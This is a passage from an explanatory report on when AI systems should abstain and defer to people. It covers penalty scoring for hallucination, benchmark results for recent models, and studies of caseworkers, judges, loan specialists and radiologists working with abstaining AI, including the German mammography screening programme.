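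Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, answering then earns an expected

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is above *t*. Abstaining earns zero.

| Threshold *t* | Calculation | Penalty for an error |
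|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75/0.25 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9/0.1 | 9 |

The 2025 preprint wrongly gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile from a 67% chance of being right upwards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version in *Nature*, gives the correct penalty of 3.

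The penalty is Chow's rule in a different unit, and the benefits office's 80% rule corresponds to a penalty of 4.

A model's total score is above zero exactly when the share of its answers that are correct is above *t*. If the total is negative, an office with a threshold of *t* would have done better to switch the model off and use a fallback, provided the fallback is no worse than the value the scoring gives to an abstention.

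The scoring argument convincingly describes what current tests reward, but it is harder to show that the scoring causes the guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence by testing Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, lowered abstention. This result is consistent with the argument, but it comes from only one series of models.

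### Results for newer models

For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested four models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Scores with penalties of 0 and 1 are enough to calculate how many questions each model answered and how many answers were wrong. The figures below are approximate because the published scores have only two decimal places.

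| Model | Coverage: alone, with the check | Selective risk: alone, with the check | Correct answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99%, 70% | 28%, 13% | 71%, 61% |
| GPT-5 | 93%, 56% | 47%, 25% | 49%, 42% |
| Grok 4 | 96%, 51% | 49%, 29% | 49%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67%, 54% | 45%, 37% | 37%, 34% |

The check reduced selective risk in all four models but also reduced the number of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at the last column would leave it out. Under the office's 80% rule, which tolerates a selective risk of up to 20%, only Gemini 3 Pro with the check would have been worth using on these questions. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained far more often than the others, but 45% of the answers it gave were still wrong, so frequent abstention does not prove that a model abstains on the right questions.

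Telling the models about the scoring helped somewhat. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check. By the shortcut above, fewer than 75% of their answers were correct at a penalty of 3, where answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% were correct at a penalty of 9, where the threshold was 90%. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. They used default settings without tuning the models, so the table is a poor basis for choosing between suppliers.

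OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the model's accuracy on its AA-Omniscience knowledge test at 57%, the highest at the time, and its "hallucination rate" at 86%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Those were 43% of the questions, so the model answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained or answered in part on only about 6%.

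So about 61% of GPT-5.5's definite answers were correct. It would score about 0.20 with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, and about −0.54 with a penalty of 3. This is a secondhand report about one model, and the test uses difficult factual questions, not benefit claims. Still, the result suggests that a model can set a record for knowledge and rarely decline to answer.

Kalai and colleagues concede that people seldom put a confidence threshold in their questions. An office could put one in every request, because it is better placed than most users to work out how much harm an error would do. It would then have to check whether the model follows the threshold.

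### Checking a claim against evidence

A system can also abstain because the documents it is given don't support an answer, regardless of what the model learned in training. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes such a system for scientific claims. A language model first splits a claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, and marks at least one as critical. A second, smaller model compares each condition with each sentence of evidence and estimates how likely the sentence is to support or contradict it. The system then labels the condition as supported, contradicted or missing.

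Fixed rules turn these labels into a verdict. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the system rejects the claim. It accepts the claim only if the evidence supports every critical condition. Otherwise, the verdict is "not enough information". The system calculates its confidence separately, and abstains from giving any verdict if that confidence is below a threshold.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested the system with six language models on two datasets, SciFact (scientific claims) and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). The models differed only modestly in accuracy. Abstaining on low-confidence cases substantially reduced the error rate at moderate coverage, even where a better model brought little improvement. The researchers conclude that knowing when the evidence is sufficient matters more than picking the best model.

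The system can decline to answer in two ways. "Not enough information" means that the documents are insufficient and the caseworker needs to get more. An abstention means that the system may have failed to read documents that were adequate.

The confidence score has a weakness that the cleaner's case exposes. For each critical condition, the system subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support and ignores the sign. It then takes the largest of these numbers as its confidence in the verdict. Suppose the claim is that the cleaner earned more than the limit in March, and it has two critical conditions:

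| Condition | Support | Contradiction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her employer paid two wages in March that together exceed the limit | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| She worked for both wages in March | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The rule for claims gives the right verdict, "not enough information", with a confidence of 0.97. But for PubMedQA, Abdaljalil and colleagues use a looser rule, which answers "yes" if the evidence supports one critical condition and contradicts none of the others. They chose it because a research summary can justify an answer without covering every point. If the office phrased the same matter as a question, this rule would answer "yes", also with a confidence of 0.97, because the unestablished fact doesn't lower the score. No threshold below 0.97 would stop that answer. An office that adopts a design like this should use the smallest difference among the critical conditions,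 so that one unestablished condition is enough to make the system abstain.

Abdaljalil and colleagues also assume that abstaining does no harm, and that wrongly accepting a claim does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If abstaining really did no harm, then under Chow's rule the system should abstain unless it was certain. They avoid this by comparing error rates at different levels of coverage. The assumption that abstaining does almost no harm may be reasonable for a scientist who can leave a claim out of a review, but not for the benefits office.

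### Fewer errors overall, more for some groups

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstaining models on five datasets of images and text. As the models withheld more low-confidence answers, average accuracy rose, but the gaps in accuracy between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

The ranking condition explains how. Suppose 900 of the office's 1,000 claims come from people with one job and 100 from people with two. These figures are also invented, but the totals match the earlier ones.

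| Claimants | Wrong if the system answers everything | Wrong among the answers under the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|
| One job | 54 of 900 (6%) | 15 of 750 (2%) |
| Two jobs | 46 of 100 (46%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The 80% rule halves the overall error rate but makes the answers for people with two jobs slightly less accurate. The system would have got 29 of the 50 two-job claims it withheld right (58%), but it got only 50% of the two-job claims it answered right. It had ranked the answered claims above the withheld ones, so the ranking was in the wrong order for this group, although it was fine across all claims.

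Jones and colleagues found that this happens especially when a model has learned a shortcut that works in most cases but misleads it in a few. In one of their datasets, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model that relies on the background will be confidently wrong about a duck on land. In the office, an example of such a shortcut is "two wages in one month means extra work".

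As a remedy, they trained models to reduce error in the group where it was highest, instead of the average error. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together when the models answered everything, and withholding low-confidence answers then improved accuracy in every group. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a way to make a given confidence score mean the same chance of being right in every group.

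The office could also take the cheaper option of referring every claim from someone with two jobs. The system then answers 750 claims, getting 15 wrong, and refers 250. If reviewers get 15% of those wrong, that adds about 38 errors, for a total of about 53, compared with 70 under the 80% rule alone. This takes 50 more reviews and works only if reviewers are no worse at two-job claims than at others. The office must also know which group matters. The number of jobs is in the file, but the office may hold no data on a claimant's ethnicity or disability, in which case it can't draw up the table.

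### From a benchmark to an office

Benchmark designers choose what share of the questions are unanswerable, and that share affects precision, the proportion of abstentions that are justified. Suppose a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, 94% of its abstentions are justified. If only 40 of the office's 1,000 claims lack a necessary fact, the model refers 32 of them, along with 48 that it could have answered. Only 40% of the referrals are then justified, and the specialist may start to treat them as a nuisance. The high precision in AbstentionBench could fall in the same way.

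The cleaner's file also looks complete, whereas a careful reader can see that something is missing when researchers delete the first half of a maths problem. A model could detect the missing month only if it had learned how payroll feeds work, and good results on truncated maths problems are weak evidence that it has.

None of these tests sends abstained cases to a fallback with a real queue, because an abstention in a benchmark ends the case. Benchmarks also cannot show whether caseworkers treat an abstention as a request to investigate or as permission to do nothing.

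The office can at least test the ranking on its own claims, but it needs a fair number of them. In the earlier example, 3% of answers were wrong in the band between 80% and 90% confidence, and 6.2% were wrong above 90%. If the specialist checks 100 random claims from each band, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the lower band shows at least as many errors as the upper one, which would hide the fault. With 500 from each band, that chance falls to about 1%, but she has to determine whether 1,000 claims are correct, including many that nobody has disputed.

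## Experiments with people: what abstention and confidence labels do to their decisions

A caseworker can ignore a sound recommendation or follow a bad one. Giving automated advice too much weight is called automation bias, and giving it too little is automation neglect. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, describe both with a formula from the economist David Grether. In terms of odds, it is

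odds after the advice = odds before the advice × (strength of the AI's evidence)^α.

An α of 1 gives the advice its proper weight. A higher α indicates automation bias, and a lower one indicates automation neglect. If the caseworker has no view of her own about the cleaner, her odds before the advice are even. The system's 83% corresponds to odds of 83 to 17, or about 4.9 to 1.

| α | How sure the caseworker is that the cleaner has lost her right | Cheapest choice at the office's costs, given that belief |
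|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | Continue the payment |
| 1 | 83% | Refer the case |
| 2 | 96% | Stop the payment |

Both mistakes have the same practical result here, which is that nobody phones the employer.

### Judges with and without a risk assessment

Most experiments on AI advice use invented decisions, but a few have used real court cases. The Dane County experiment, which supplied the data on flags for violent crime, also tested whether the risk assessment helped the judge decide on cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Huang, Imai and others, 2024) found that the assessment did not make those decisions more accurate.

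They count a decision as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would otherwise have got into trouble, for example by missing court, or doesn't require it from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done without it, but random assignment gets around this. In an invented example, the judge decides 1,000 cases with the assessment and 1,000 without.

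| | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no trouble | 560 | 572 |
| Released without bail, trouble | 140 | 148 |
| Had to post cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without an assessment, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judge released 12 more of these people when she had the assessment, so she must have demanded bail needlessly from about 12 fewer. She also made 8 more mistaken releases, so she made about 4 fewer errors in total. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many of the 300 needed bail. If a mistaken release counts twice as much as needless bail, the assessment made her decisions slightly worse overall.

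Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judge. They could calculate only a range, because an algorithm would release some people whom the judge did not. Both the risk score and a large language model classified cases less accurately than the judge.

This result also implies that the judge's disagreements with the score helped on balance, because a judge and an algorithm can differ in accuracy only on cases where they disagree. In 2023, however, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions by many judges and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The Dane County experiment involved a single judge, who may have been one of the minority whose overrides improve on the algorithm.

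Earlier studies of such tools reached conflicting results. In *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues list three unpublished comparisons of courts before and after reforms that included the same assessment. Two found that releases without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points, with no change in missed court dates or new crimes. The third found that missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. The reforms included other changes, so the assessment may have contributed little to these results. In an older randomised trial, the share of defendants released on their own word rose from 14% to 60%, but that programme combined a simple risk tool with phone reminders.

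*Man and machine* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. For the benefits office, this means that a caseworker's power to reject recommendations helps only to the extent that she has good reasons for rejecting them. The office can check whether she does by following up a sample of the recommendations each caseworker overrode.

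### A full score or a simple yes or no

If people give a score the wrong weight, showing them less of it may help. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this with 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. The specialists read simplified versions of real loan applications and approved applicants they expected to repay on time. They earned ten cents for each correct decision. An AI system trained on about 300,000 other applications from the same lender supplied the risk scores.

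Each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they saw only the application, and in another they also saw the AI system's score from 0 to 100. In the other three, they learned only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a cutoff of 50 would work best. They start from the probability at which both decisions have the same expected payoff for someone who has only the score. In the experiment, that was a 50% chance of repayment, because both kinds of correct decision paid the same. With the benefits office's costs, the label would change at a one-in-nine chance of eligibility.

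A yes-or-no label works by grouping cases with different scores. Suppose a specialist dislikes an application that scores 55. If she sees the 55, she may think it is too close to call and trust her own judgement. If she sees only "above 50", the application could just as well have scored 90, so she is more likely to approve it. But if the score is 90, showing it might persuade her when "above 50" doesn't.

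The full score is always best for a specialist who weighs evidence perfectly. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that some yes-or-no label is better than the full score for any other specialist, provided that whoever sets the threshold knows what the specialist thinks of the application. Without that knowledge, the break-even point is approximately the best threshold under two main conditions. A small change in the threshold must hardly affect who follows the label, and the cases in which people follow it must be similar to the cases in which they don't.

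| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did 4 percentage points better with the predicted threshold than with the full score, and 6 points better than without AI. Comparing decisions on the same applications reduces the 4-point difference to about 3 points, which is still statistically significant. They also took about 43 seconds per application with the predicted threshold, roughly 3 seconds less than with the full score. They seemed to be faster than without AI too, but times without AI varied too much to be sure.

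The other two thresholds did no better than the full score, so simplifying a label isn't enough by itself. The specialists were not good at choosing a threshold. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them for their ideal threshold, many chose a number above 50.

Always following the AI system would have been right 82% of the time, and approving everyone 66%. The specialists with the best label therefore still overruled the system too often. Following it was a good policy for them because they had no information that the system lacked. A caseworker, however, can ask for a wage slip. A label that made the caseworker follow the system more often would do harm in the cleaner's case, where the system's evidence is incomplete.

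Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite a contrary result from Agarwal and colleagues, who found in 2025 that simplified scores were no better than full ones for people checking facts online. The two studies differed in their participants, their task and the theory behind their labels, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

None of the five conditions included abstention. McLaughlin and Spiess had earlier studied something closer to it in a mathematical model, where people fear being blamed if they go against a recommendation and are wrong. In that model, it can help to give a recommendation only when the score is very high or very low, and otherwise show only the score.

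### How people read confidence words

Many confidence labels use words instead of scores. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%, so a reader who knows one scale can misread the other.

In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues began testing the terms the IPCC uses for probability by giving people sentences from its reports and asking what probability each term conveyed. Their larger 2014 study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, had samples from 24 countries in 17 languages. People generally read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their readings closer to the IPCC's definitions and helped them tell the terms apart.

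In the benefits office, a caseworker who reads "very likely" as 70% might continue a payment that the office meant her to stop, or refer a case that needs no review. The screen could easily display "very likely (90–100%)" instead, but that wouldn't show whether the estimate is based on 12 files or 1,000. Also, Budescu's participants were members of the public who were reading about the climate and had no decision to make.

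Language models often give an explanation with their answers but no confidence label. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from models such as GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the confidence they measured inside the model, which the participants didn't see.

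Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates moved closer to that confidence, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

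Matching an explanation's wording to the model's internal confidence works only as well as that confidence reflects accuracy. If the model is 99% confident about an outdated earnings limit, its explanation will be firm and wrong. The models are also no longer current, although the finding about length concerns readers more than models. An office that wants caseworkers to judge recommendations on the evidence could start by limiting the length of explanations.

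### When the system withholds advice

An AI that can abstain sometimes gives a person no advice, and this may change how she treats the next piece of advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered online experiment, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They recruited 600 people in the United States and kept 455 after excluding bots and people who failed an attention check or misunderstood the instructions.

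Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or investing $5,000. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, saw the AI system's response, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

Wolczynski and colleagues divided the participants at random into two groups:

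- In the abstention group (242 people), the system gave advice on six of the eight decisions. On two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth, it displayed only "No advice available."
- In the always-advised group (213 people), the system gave advice every time. On two decisions chosen in the same way, it recommended a good option that the participant had not picked, even if her own choice was just as good.

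On the last two decisions, the system advised every participant to take a good option other than the one they had chosen, so accepting the advice meant switching.

| Participants | Accepted advice: always-advised group | Accepted advice: abstention group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

"Expert" here means only that a participant rated their own financial skills highly. Participants' actual performance on the problems made no detectable difference to how they reacted to abstention.

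The difference between the two kinds of participant is statistically significant (p = 0.016 in the main model). The lower acceptance among the others is not significant on its own, so abstention may have made them less willing to accept advice or may have had no effect on them. Across all participants, the acceptance rate is about 64% in both groups, so an office that looked only at the average in a trial would conclude that abstention had changed nothing.

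The experiment withheld advice at random, which no sensible system would do, and all the advice was correct in both groups. Any difference in acceptance therefore has to come from how people reacted to a system that sometimes gives no advice. If the system had withheld its weak advice instead, the remaining advice would have been better, and people might have accepted more of it for that reason.

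The experiment had no bad advice to withhold, so it can show only the harm of withholding good advice, not the benefit of withholding bad advice. The last column below is the sum of the average results for the eight decisions.

| Participants | Correct on decisions 1–2 | Correct on 3–6 | Correct on 7–8 | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, always advised | 89% | 85% | 78% | 6.7 |
| Experts, abstention | 88% | 82% | 87% | 6.8 |
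| Others, always advised | 91% | 93% | 90% | 7.3 |
| Others, abstention | 93% | 84% | 85% | 6.9 |

The self-rated experts did slightly worse while the system was withholding advice but made up the loss afterwards. The others did 9 percentage points worse during that phase and never recovered. The experts' gain at the end is smaller than it looks, because 71% of those in the abstention group had already chosen a good option on the last two decisions before seeing any advice, compared with 65% in the other group. Allowing for this difference, abstention still improved the experts' final answers relative to the non-experts' (p = 0.036), but Wolczynski and colleagues call the result exploratory.

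### Why the confident participants kept listening

Abstention seems to have kept experts from accepting advice less often over time. Wolczynski and colleagues found that when experts' first answers were wrong, both groups initially accepted advice at similar rates (61% with abstention and 57% without). Later, the rate was 67% with abstention but had dropped to 41% among experts who always got advice. These figures come from only 182 decisions.

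Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own opinion. After the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how demanding this had been. Experts averaged 2.6 with constant advice and 2.1 with abstention, while the other participants averaged 2.8 in both conditions.

The explanation is plausible but accounts for only a small part of the effect. By the paper's own calculation, reduced effort raised the experts' acceptance by about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points to be explained. The participants also rated the effort after making all their decisions, so those who had stopped listening may have remembered the advice as more tiresome than it was.

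Another possible explanation is annoyance. The always-advised participants heard about three disagreements in the first six decisions and the others about one, partly because the system kept recommending a second good option to people who already had one. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether the experts who heard more disagreements accepted less advice later, and found no sign of it. But with only 55 experts in that group, the margin of error is wide enough that two extra disagreements could account for the whole effect. Among the other participants, those who heard more disagreements accepted slightly more advice, which counts against annoyance as a general explanation.

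The instructions may also matter. They told the abstention group that the system gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, and that this advice reflected high confidence. In fact, the system withheld correct advice at random. The experts in the two groups behaved alike until the first abstention, so the description alone didn't produce the effect, but it may have shaped how they interpreted the abstentions. The experiment didn't test a less flattering explanation, such as the one an office would have to give if its system abstained because a payroll feed was incomplete.

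The session lasted about 15 minutes. A specialist in irregular earnings who sees 60 cases in ten working days has far more time to tire of advice or get used to working without it. For now, the result supports reporting acceptance separately for experienced and new caseworkers, but not withholding good recommendations from anybody.

### What to tell the person who receives the case

A system that refers a case can also pass on its best guess. The cleaner's file could reach the specialist with the message "83%: stop", with a note that the system was unsure, or with no message at all. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues compared such messages in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). Their participants judged wildlife camera photographs on which an AI system had abstained. The experiment varied whether participants saw the system's prediction and whether they were told that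 it had deferred the case to them.

People were most accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. This is probably because the system defers the cases it tends to get wrong. Showing people its prediction on these cases invites automation bias, while telling them that a case is difficult may encourage them to look harder.

This experiment tested one task with one system, and the later experiments with loan specialists and financial decisions don't repeat it. It suggests that the office could use a message such as "Referred: the payroll feed does not show the month worked", without the 83%. The specialist would also know from that message what to ask the employer.

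The loan experiment offers little evidence that the office would do better to show her the 83% after she has formed her own view. Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly varied whether the specialists saw the application or the AI system's signal first, and the order had no systematic effect on their decisions. Requiring them in some cases to state their own estimate before seeing the second piece of information made no systematic difference either.

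### A research assistant that says "I don't know"

The World Bank has tried abstention with people using an AI for their own work. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes AVA, a research assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports. One part of AVA drafts an answer, and another scores it on how many of its claims the reports support and on whether independent sources agree. If either score is too low or there is too little evidence, AVA replies that it doesn't know, gives a short reason, and suggests other ways to ask.

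More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part. AVA declined to answer between 40% and 70% of questions while the library held only about 50 reports. In July 2025 the World Bank expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports, and the share of declined questions fell below 10% and stayed there. An office with a high abstention rate might likewise do better to add the missing data than to adjust the threshold.

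Karnatak and colleagues interviewed 20 users of AVA, and most welcomed its abstentions. Some took "I don't know" as a sign that research on their question was lacking, and others rephrased the question until they got an answer. One user said AVA was credible because it doesn't fabricate. Inferring this from a refusal is risky, because a system that declines some questions can still be wrong about others.

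Two of the 20 saw the abstentions as a limitation of the system. One said that if AVA kept abstaining, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Another user found the phrase "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to ask what he meant. Karnatak and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Wester and colleagues in 2024, in which people found a bare refusal more frustrating than one that suggested something else to try.

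The remark about Google matters beyond politeness because if a user takes an unanswered question to a search engine or a less cautious chatbot, that tool becomes the fallback, and its errors can end up in the user's report.

Interviews can show how people interpret an abstention, including reactions the designers hadn't thought of, but not how common each reaction is, whether AVA abstained on the right questions, or whether abstention improved anyone's decisions. Karnatak and colleagues chose the 20 interviewees from survey respondents who had agreed to a follow-up. People who gave up after one "I don't know" were probably less likely to be among them, and 73% of all users never came back for a second session. The interviewer had also worked on AVA as an intern at the World Bank, which may have made some interviewees more polite.

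People who were offered AVA did not report saving significantly more time with AI tools than the trial's control group, who were still waiting for access. The 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week in Karnatak and colleagues' summary comes from comparing people who used AVA repeatedly with people who used it once. Their table of results gives 1.8 to 3.3 hours for that comparison, and neither figure is significant at the usual 5% level. People who found AVA useful were presumably more likely to return, so the comparison would favour repeated use even if AVA saved nobody any time. Everyone with access had the version that abstains, so the trial can't separate the effect of abstention from that of the citations or the library.

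## Hospital deployments: AI that reports only some cases

The trial of AVA recorded how people felt about the assistant and how much time they thought it saved them. Hospitals record cancers, infections and deaths, so researchers there can also check what happened to patients. Radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme and nurses in two San Diego emergency departments have each used an AI system that withholds part of its output.

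### Two thresholds for a mammogram

In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, where they can decide to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists find a cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women, so most of their reading work is confirming that mammograms show no cancer.

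*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed an approach called decision referral. An AI model scores each scan from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and two thresholds divide the scores into three groups. Scans below the lower threshold are tagged "normal". Scans above the upper threshold activate a "safety net". If the radiologist calls such a scan unsuspicious, the system marks the suspicious area and shows a warning to reconsider. The model abstains on scans in between, giving them no label and referring them to the radiologist, who reads them as she would have without AI.

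Leibig and colleagues chose the two thresholds by comparing different pairs on scans they had kept out of training. They wanted the pair that would help a single radiologist find the most cancers without making her flag more healthy women. With the best pair, 3% of cancers scored below the lower threshold and would be tagged as normal, while 2% of healthy women's scans scored above the upper one and would be marked as highly suspicious.

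They then simulated the approach on 82,851 old scans from two screening sites that had played no part in developing the model.

| Who decides | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Scans correctly tagged normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| The AI alone, on every scan | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, thresholds at 97% and 95% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 63.0% |
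| Referral, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |

Although the model did worse than a radiologist when it had to decide every scan, the two together did better than a radiologist alone when the model left the middle group to her. The fourth row shows the effect of abstaining less often. With the upper threshold at 95%, about 22 more healthy women in every 1,000 would be flagged, and the radiologist would find one more cancer for every 7,000 women screened.

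The simulation assumed radiologists would accept every tag and warning. It also included only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had found, so it couldn't show whether the safety net catches cancers both readers miss. Vara, which makes the system, paid for the study.

### The German screening programme

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a commercial version of the system in routine use. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites examined the scans of 461,818 women, 260,739 of them with AI support and 201,079 without. The AI tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal, triggered the safety net for 1.5%, and left about 42% unlabelled. Unlike in the simulation, radiologists read every scan, including the ones tagged normal.

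After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 without it. Finding these cells early may spare a woman an invasive cancer or lead to treatment she never needed. Invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could also be due to chance.

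The table follows the safety net in the AI group.

| Step | Scans | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The score was above the upper threshold | 3,959 | – |
| The radiologist had called the scan unsuspicious and saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| The consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

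According to Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the safety net. That is probably too strong, because the warning appears as soon as one radiologist calls the scan unsuspicious, and the other radiologist may have flagged it anyway. The warnings account for at most 0.8 of the 1.0 additional cancers detected per 1,000 women.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Nobody knows yet how many of these rejections spared a healthy woman a recall and how many missed a cancer.

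Radiologists also overruled the normal tag. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 scans tagged normal to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 of the women. Of these, 20 had cancer, or one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for about every 6 recalls among the other scans. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among scans that the AI had rated normal, a rate of 2.3 per 10,000 such scans, compared with 1.3 in the AI group.

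The tag may have made radiologists in the AI group less watchful, which would be automation bias. But 45 cancers are too few to rule out chance, and these radiologists didn't recall a smaller share of the women concerned (1.2% with AI and 1.1% without).

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. The recall rate would have been 15.0% lower and the detection rate still 16.7% higher than without AI. The 20 women whose cancers radiologists found despite the normal tag would have received a normal result.

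### How radiologists' choices skewed the comparison

The study took place in a running screening programme, without random assignment. Each radiologist chose whether to use the AI viewer or the usual software for each scan. A scan counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer.

Radiologists could see the normal tags in the worklist before opening a scan. During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists were using the AI viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switching to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because consensus conferences went more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same software. As a result, the AI group had a higher proportion of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% in the control group.

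Eisemann and colleagues dropped their original analysis and tested several others on simulated data. Only one gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. It estimates how likely each scan was to be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag, then weights the scan by its estimated chance of being in the group it was not in.

Suppose a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 900 of 1,000 scans tagged normal and for 300 of 1,000 other scans. Each tagged scan gets a weight of 0.1 in the AI group and 0.9 in the control group, so the tagged scans have a weighted total of 90 in each group. The other scans get weights of 0.7 in the AI group and 0.3 in the control group, for a weighted total of 210 in each. Scans tagged normal make up 75% of the AI group and 12.5% of the control group before weighting, and 30% of both groups after it.

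| | With AI: raw, adjusted | Without AI: raw, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4, 6.7 | 6.0, 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5, 37.4 | 38.4, 38.3 |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 14.5%, 17.9% | 15.6%, 14.9% |

The detection rate was higher with AI before and after the adjustment, but the recall rate was 16% higher with AI in the raw figures and lower after the adjustment. The raw increase probably arose because radiologists who recall many women anyway used the AI viewer more often. The easy scans can't explain it, since they should have lowered the AI group's recall rate. The adjustment removes differences between radiologists by comparing scans read by the same pair. The claim that AI found more cancers without more recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

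To check the model, the researchers adjusted for individual radiologists instead of pairs and found a 19.0% increase in detection. They also ran the analysis on a placebo, where the true effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. The margin of error on that result ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check would not have revealed a moderate bias.

### Cancers found between screenings

A higher detection rate is most useful if fewer women find a cancer themselves between screening appointments. Eisemann and colleagues expected to know more about these interval cancers after two to three years of follow-up. Searches in October 2026 found no published results.

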